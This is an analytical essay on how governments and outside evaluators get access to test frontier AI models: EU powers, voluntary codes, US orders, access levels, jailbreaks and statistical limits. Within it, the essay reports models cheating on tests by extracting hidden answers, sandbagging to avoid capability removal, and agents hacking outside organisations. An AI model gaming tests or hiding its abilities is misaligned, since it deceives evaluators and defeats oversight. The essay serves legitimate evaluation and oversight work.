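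Becoming a customer would not have solved this for UK AISI, because the public counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, has stricter protections that make a low score harder to interpret. The institute therefore could not check Anthropic's remaining inability claim in biology on the less protected version before the company's partners received it.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Even a few weeks' delay can push testing past a model's release, when the developer has less reason to change its plans.

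The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra to UK AISI the following month. After the reversal, American companies could share their models with Britain but did not have to, and a company could still supply a more heavily protected version than before.

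### Tests of open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can fine-tune the model without the developer's permission. This removes most of the obstacles testers face with closed models, though they still need computing power and skill.

CAISI has tested at least one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It tested the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, but that doesn't establish whether it also fine-tuned the model.

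The two governments had less freedom in their joint assessment of Kimi K3 because Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights. At that stage, the testers would have needed Moonshot's help to fine-tune the model, as they would with a closed American model.

Whether fine-tuning is necessary depends on what the government wants to know. NIST says that CAISI's agreements with American companies are partly meant to give the government a clear understanding of international competition in AI. For that purpose, it makes sense to compare Chinese and American models as their developers released them. But an unmodified model's score is not an upper bound on what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the weights. To estimate that, CAISI would have to train the model for the dangerous task and report the scores before and after, the kind of training it used and roughly how much it spent.

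Fine-tuning public models would also give government testers practice, and a team that raised those models' scores could show that it had the skill to fine-tune a closed model. The gain would be a rough guide to how much a closed model of similar ability might improve with the same training. Testers would still need to test the closed model itself, because it may have been trained differently and may have more ability left to uncover.

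## What laws, codes and executive orders entitle a tester to

UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to provide access to its model for testing, and to fine a developer that refuses. But the EU's binding rules do not mention helpful-only models, checkpoints or fine-tuning, so a tester would have to argue that broader wording covers them.

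| Instrument | Pre-safeguard model | Checkpoints | Fine-tuning | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with its 2026 implementing regulation | Not named, but probably covered if the developer has one | Not named, and open to dispute | Not named, but possible with the weights or staff-level access | Only at the risk of a fine |
| EU Code of Practice | Named, "if it exists" | Not named | Named as a testing method, but not as a form of access | Yes, by not signing, and signatories have some discretion |
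| US Executive Order 14409 | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Yes |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | No | No | No | They create no right to test |

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The Commission may request access through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On that wording alone, a developer might have offered little more than black-box access to the released product.

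*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out much deeper access for the European Commission. The Commission can now ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". If the Commission needs to keep its tests confidential, it can make the developer switch off logging.

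A filter that blocks answers in a hacking test clearly impedes measurement of hacking ability, so the Commission has a strong case for having it disabled. Trained refusals are harder because they are part of the model. If the developer's staff use a helpful-only version, employee-level access should cover it. If no such version exists, the developer could argue that a duty to give access does not require it to train one. The Commission could then ask for the weights and remove the refusals itself.

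The Commission's case for access is weakest for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved earlier in training. Some employees can open these copies, but the Commission's power extends to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that a copy from three months earlier is a different model. The Commission would have to show that it needed the earlier copy to evaluate the current one, for example because a dangerous skill seemed to vanish after safety training.

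To fine-tune a model, the Commission could ask for the weights or for the training tools that the developer's employees use. Permission to change the system's state "during interaction" would probably not be enough, since this seems to mean altering a session, not retraining the model. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, which should be easy to show when a developer claims that even someone who stole the weights could not make the model dangerous. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of its access, but the regulation does not explicitly entitle it to a training budget, which could run to millions of dollars for a serious attempt.

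Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. It could use the dialogue to find out which versions and checkpoints exist, so it knows what to request.

### What happens if a developer refuses

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. In September, a spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of recalls.

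Delay may be a more realistic tactic than refusal. A developer can ask for a longer deadline or object to the outside experts the Commission has chosen. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and a model close to launch could be on sale by then. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

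Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not specify when in a model's life testing may begin, so a developer might contest a demand to test a model that only its own staff were using.

### How the AI Office has used its powers so far

The AI Office appears to have asked only for information so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that these requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the Office.

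The EU AI Office also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

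These requests could lead to testing, because inadequate answers to a formal request are one of the two grounds for an evaluation. But there is no public sign that the Office has used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay for Anthropic's model at three months. The public accounts do not identify a legal basis for this access or the safeguards on the versions ENISA received. ENISA's access is therefore not evidence that the AI Office has used its own powers, or that ENISA had a pre-safeguard model.

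Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can hire outside experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or any other provider in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but people who have experience fine-tuning frontier models often gained it at the companies that make them.

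Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the labs. She argues that access alone would not be enough, because developers would still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and would not have to disclose those decisions. She wants a public taxonomy to make these choices visible.

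### What signatories to the Code of Practice promise

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign must comply by other means. The code's access terms, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give model access to the developer's own evaluators and independent outside ones, but not to the AI Office. Signatories must, however, send the AI Office a detailed report on each model before release.

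Signatories to the Code promise evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". It can also include the model's written reasoning and internal calculations. The teams should have engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a capability score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most systemic risks and testing methods. Outside testers have often had much less time, but a signatory could depart from this guideline with good reason.

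Independent outside evaluators should get the same access, information and time. A signatory does not have to use outside evaluators if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories make a firmer promise about testing after release. They agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest mitigations. Here "as appropriate" does not qualify the choice of versions, although the exception for similarly safe models still applies. Signatories also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally not to delay publication for more than 30 business days.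 METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its gpt-oss review. But a tester who first gets a helpful-only model after launch cannot influence the release decision.

The Code is less clear about fine-tuning. Signatories promise elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least matches what the relevant attackers could do, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one example of how to achieve this. Outside evaluators have to meet the same standard, so they can reasonably argue that they need to fine-tune the model whenever the attacker could. A developer might respond by offering to do the fine-tuning itself and supply the resulting model, and the access terms don't clearly rule this out.

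The access terms do not mention checkpoints either, but signatories promise to run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, which can include stages of training. Their reports to the AI Office must contain all results relevant to understanding the risks and compare scores across versions of the model. The Office can also ask for more samples of the model's answers. It might therefore notice a sudden drop in a dangerous skill without receiving the earlier checkpoint, but it would be relying on the developer's own measurements.

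Britain has no comparable law. The Code's chairs noted in 2025 that UK AISI had no regulation to enforce. A signatory could choose UK AISI or CAISI as an outside evaluator, and the Code's promises would then apply. But signatories select their own evaluators, so neither institute could require a signatory to choose it.

### Three proposed levels of access

The Code leaves words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues tried to make them concrete by sorting access into three levels and matching each to a standard in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

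| Level | Access to the model | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, helpful-only versions, checkpoints, written reasoning, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus full access to internal calculations and fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines mathematically | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" methods |

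Helpful-only models and checkpoints belong to the lowest access level, AL1, because testers need only black-box access to use them. Fine-tuning counts as deeper access. If an agreement provides for "black-box access", the reviewer should therefore ask which versions it covers, since the term could mean only the safeguarded product or everything in AL1.

Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation. The Code supports that interpretation well for helpful-only models, which it names, but less well for checkpoints. They infer that signatories probably need to supply checkpoints because signatories promise to share versions with the fewest mitigations, but a version with few safeguards is not the same as a copy from earlier in training. They also reserve full access to internal calculations for AL3, although the Code lists several kinds of internal data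 among the things evaluators may need.

Another passage in the Code supports deeper access than AL1. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If Charnock and colleagues are right that unfiltered fine-tuning is state of the art, outside evaluators should often receive it for a model that might be near a danger threshold. The researchers similarly suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models and AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and they think developers can clearly provide AL2. AL3 would be more experimental, because they found no case of outside evaluators trying such methods on a closed model.

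### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no equivalent of Article 92. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that the order creates no licensing requirement, no mandatory safety testing and no government veto. Developers can decline to take part, and those that participate still decide when to release their models.

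The American government can ask for at most 30 days under the order, whereas signatories to the Code treat 20 business days, usually 28 calendar days, as a reasonable minimum.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which national security agencies identify using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres do not depend on developers for money.

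The choice of version matters even at this first step, because a model that refuses many of the benchmark's tasks might score below the threshold, and the government would then not ask for the 30 days of access. The agencies could avoid this by testing a helpful-only version, but the public does not know whether they do. A benchmark of cyber capabilities also cannot confirm that a model is unable to help with biological weapons.

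The order does not settle what developers hand over. WilmerHale expected the scope of the materials, the treatment of model weights and the identity of the recipients to "require careful negotiation". CBS News reported that the White House completed a framework for the testing in August but had not published it by 10 September.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law, then sued for it. The government released 132 pages of records in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, and he reports nothing about which versions of a model the government would test. The framework may include helpful-only models, checkpoints or fine-tuning, but outsiders cannot verify this.

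Taking part is voluntary under the order, but WilmerHale notes that its provisions may over time enter government purchasing rules and contracts. A developer that wanted federal customers might then have little choice about taking part, though that would still not settle which version of its model it had to supply. The order also adds a classified layer to CAISI's existing voluntary agreements with developers.

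### State laws and a federal bill

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law, as signed, gives a state agency the right to test a model. A disclosure under the California law could help a reviewer decide what to ask next, but it would not necessarily show whether the outside evaluators had a helpful-only version of the model.

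The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to supply material on request, which could include the weights. With the weights, the department could remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it. Unlike the executive order, the bill would also bar developers from deploying a system until they had complied.

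## What can be concluded without deeper access

Outside the EU, a developer can usually refuse to give a reviewer any of these kinds of access, but the reviewer may still have to advise a government about the model. If testing shows that any version of the model is capable of serious harm, even the released product with every safeguard on, that is enough to reject the developer's claim.

A success shows that a model has the tested skill only if the model did not cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model in the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating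 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not consider either figure robust. UK AISI found that every model in its analysis of cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time. A reviewer should therefore read the transcript of a surprising success before relying on it. Cheating can itself demonstrate a worrying skill, though perhaps not the one the testers meant to measure.

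The conclusions a reviewer can draw from a low score depend on which version of the model was tested. The table applies only if the test tasks represent the harm and the testers' prompts and tools were as good as an attacker's.

| Access | Strongest conclusion from a low score | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Release model only | The product did not do this under the tested conditions | The model can do it, but refused or had its answers blocked |
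| Safeguards off, with few refusals | Getting past the outside filters would probably not be enough | The model gives deliberately vague answers or hides its ability |
| Helpful-only model with visible reasoning | People who can prompt the model and add tools, but not train it, probably cannot get it to do this | The model hides its ability without writing about it, or training would add the ability |
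| Fine-tuning added | Attackers with no better data, skills or budget than the testers probably cannot get it to do this either | The model resisted the training, or someone will find a better method |

If the model still refuses often with its filters off, the reviewer can conclude little more than they could from testing the release model. Even good access does not guarantee a usable result. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. METR still had no reliable score, so it relied on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

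### What 60 failures show

Suppose a model attempts a cyberattack 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. That may not be low enough, because at a rate of 4.9%, an attacker who could also make 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

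A capability limit found in testing applies only to the tested model with the prompts, tools and computing budget used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a capability claim "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits the elicitation, meaning the methods used to draw out the model's capabilities.

More attempts can lower the upper limit on a model's success rate, but they don't improve the elicitation. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed it. A reviewer who allowed 10 million tokens per attempt would probably have seen 60 failures in 60 attempts. Extending the test to 600 failures would have lowered the upper limit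 to 0.5% and made the reviewer more confident, without showing what the model could do with a larger budget.

The attempts may also be less independent than they look. If the reviewer tried each of three tasks 20 times, and the model failed each task for the same reason every time, the 60 attempts amount to only three observations. The upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can solve is then about 63%.

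### Jailbreaking the release model

A jailbreak can stand in for a helpful-only version only if it leaves the model's abilities intact. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, checked this by making models refuse harmless questions, such as school mathematics, so that they could tell whether a jailbroken answer was right. They measured the share of accuracy lost on the questions the model answered:

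jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy. Others, which heavily rewrote the request, got past the refusals but reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A reviewer using one of those would have seen a model that answered requests but appeared to be bad at mathematics.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. The most effective jailbreak against Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. With a jailbreak like that, a reviewer could get a fair estimate of a frontier model's knowledge.

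The estimate would be much less accurate for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on such a task by an average of 40%. If a jailbroken model scored 30% on a hacking test after the same proportional loss, it would have scored 50% without the loss (0.30 ÷ 0.60). To make that correction, the reviewer would need to know the loss on that particular test, and measuring it requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

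### Fine-tuning by the developer

A developer that won't let outsiders fine-tune its model may offer to do the training itself and show them the records. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The approach improved the experiment somewhat, and OpenAI hopes to use it in other cases where it isn't practical for outsiders to run the tests. But the reviewer has to assume that the developer trained the model competently and disclosed everything relevant.

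METR made similar assumptions in late 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR says it assumed these statements were true without verifying them. A company that had never looked for better techniques could honestly have given the same assurance about sharing them. Signing a statement makes it riskier for a company to lie, but does not correct honest mistakes.

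Reviewers who see only documents can notice what a developer has failed to investigate, but they cannot run the missing experiment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. But it had the impression that Anthropic might not yet have detected some worrying behaviours, and it recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised tests or disguised its reasoning.

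Reviewers can learn more from the records if they choose which ones to read. If 5% of the failed attempts had a spurious cause, such as a broken tool, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This does not hold if the developer picks the sample. Reviewers should also check that the records come from the right model, which METR's first transcripts in the gpt-oss review did not. They should ask for the training settings, the scores of copies saved during the run, and proof that the same training could recover a skill the developer had hidden in a test copy.

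### Comparing the model with others

A reviewer cannot safely predict how much a closed model would improve with fine-tuning by testing a similar open-weight model, because the published results vary too much. Further training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Z.ai got large gains from the base model behind GLM-5.2. A reviewer who had applied the gpt-oss result to GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated what a well-equipped company could do with it.

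There may also be no open model similar enough to the newest closed ones. Comparison with an open model is more useful for casting doubt on a developer's claim than for supporting it. If a cheap round of fine-tuning makes a comparable open model dangerous, the developer should have to explain why its own model would respond differently.

A reviewer can instead compare a model with its predecessors. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes was in line with earlier progress. To estimate the longest time horizon OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had a similar model internally for about two months. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even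 20 hours too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

This method assumes that progress will not suddenly speed up. In March 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This does not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models and predates an update to METR's tasks. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. But a reviewer who had used the projection as a limit for the whole industry would probably have set the limit too low. UK AISI likewise reports that recent models exceeded its earlier trends in cybersecurity.

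The trend depends on how testers measure it. For models released over about a year, UK AISI found that cyber ability grew roughly 60% faster when testers allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A reviewer who extrapolates from tests with low token limits may therefore underestimate both the current model's ability and the pace of progress.

Trends can also provide evidence about sandbagging. Clymer's post for Redwood Research suggests that a model would struggle to underperform by just enough to stay on a smooth curve. A sandbagging model might also fail easy questions while answering harder ones, which a reviewer could notice. This check works best for abilities that improve predictably. For example, nobody knows how good a new model should be at fooling the tools researchers use to inspect its internal activity, so it could underperform at that without looking suspicious.

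### Reading the model's reasoning

A model that decides to underperform may write down its plan. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous capability tests of the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Including several versions was sensible because a habit that is hard to see in the finished model may be more obvious in another.

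The search is worthwhile because models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did so in some tests to avoid having its capabilities removed. If a reviewer finds a written plan to fail, the low score is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Finding no plan to sandbag in a model's reasoning is reassuring only if a sandbagging model would be likely to reveal one there. METR found no sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and thought the model unlikely to be able to mislead testers significantly without leaving evidence, but called its evidence weak. In April 2026, METR reported that a small amount of fine-tuning had increased four models' control over their written reasoning from an average of 2.9% to 8.8%, still a low level, on tasks unlike those in the training. But if a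 model can underperform undetected when instructed to, as GPT-6 Astra can, a reviewer cannot infer from reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging that a low score reflects the model's true ability.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened from ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

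### Setting a safety margin

A reviewer can also require the measured score to be well below the danger threshold, to leave room for what better elicitation would add. UK AISI's measurements show how to estimate part of that margin. When the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of cyber task that the most capable models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold gain. For one weaker model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a sixfold gain.

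Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer considers a 20-hour result dangerous and has tested a new model with 2.5 million tokens. Allowing only for the larger budget, the calculation is:

highest acceptable result = danger threshold ÷ expected gain = 20 hours ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9 hours

If the reviewer expects better tools and fine-tuning to increase the result by another 50%, the highest acceptable result falls to 1.9 hours (20 ÷ 10.5).

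The result can depend on which past model is used for comparison. If the new model scores 3 hours, the sixfold gain implies 18 hours, which is below the threshold, but the sevenfold gain implies 21, which is above it. UK AISI's figures are too approximate to distinguish reliably between six and seven, so a reviewer should not accept a claim that depends on the difference.

The gains from a larger token budget can also grow from one generation of models to the next. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger budgets rarely made much difference until late 2025, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. The next models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, so a reviewer's margin based on the earlier models would have been too small. On UK AISI's simulated networks, increasing the budget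 from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau.

A reviewer can replace some of this guesswork by testing the new model with larger and larger token budgets until its score stops rising. This takes money but no special access, and UK AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average. Scores may level off early in some fields. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, the score of every model UK AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget, and METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

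The allowance for fine-tuning is harder to estimate, because a reviewer without permission to train the model has to use a figure from other models, which may respond quite differently. The margin also doesn't cover a model that refused half the questions or deliberately failed them, because its score is then the wrong starting point for the calculation.

### Should a reviewer reject the claim?

Since none of these substitutes fully replaces access, a reviewer could simply reject any inability claim that the developer won't let outsiders check properly. The main argument for doing so is that the developer controls access, so if reviewers accept low scores from heavily protected models, a company can make its claim look stronger by giving them less access. Charnock and colleagues also conclude that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, evaluators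 with only black-box access would struggle to find some hidden flaws even if they knew everything about the training data.

One objection is that the rule would require expensive tests of clearly weak models. A small company whose model is years behind the best might have to produce a helpful-only version, support weeks of testing and pay for fine-tuning, just to confirm what a few ordinary tests already suggest. Government testers would also have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

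This is a good reason to start with tests that take little effort. UK AISI has described a system that begins with automated tests and follows up concerning or surprising results with more intensive work. For a plainly weak model, a reviewer could run such tests and compare the results with those of a stronger model that outsiders have already fine-tuned and found to be below the danger threshold. Developers already make such comparisons, as Anthropic did between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

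A reviewer can sometimes infer that a model is not capable of serious harm because a stronger model was tested and found not to be, but this inference has limits. A model trained mainly on genetic data might do badly on every general test and still be dangerous in biology, so the reviewer has to ask about specialised training. The stronger model's result must also be recent enough to reflect current tools. If the new model scores unexpectedly badly in just one dangerous field, the reviewer should investigate before treating the score as further evidence of weakness.

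With those exceptions, the rule is reasonable for models near the frontier or close to a danger threshold. A reviewer can reject the claim without declaring the model dangerous or banning its release. The developer can still argue that its safeguards are strong enough, or make a narrower claim that the evidence supports. For instance, after 60 failed attempts with the safeguards on, the reviewer could report that the product did not complete the attack under the tested conditions, and that nobody outside the company has established whether the underlying model could.
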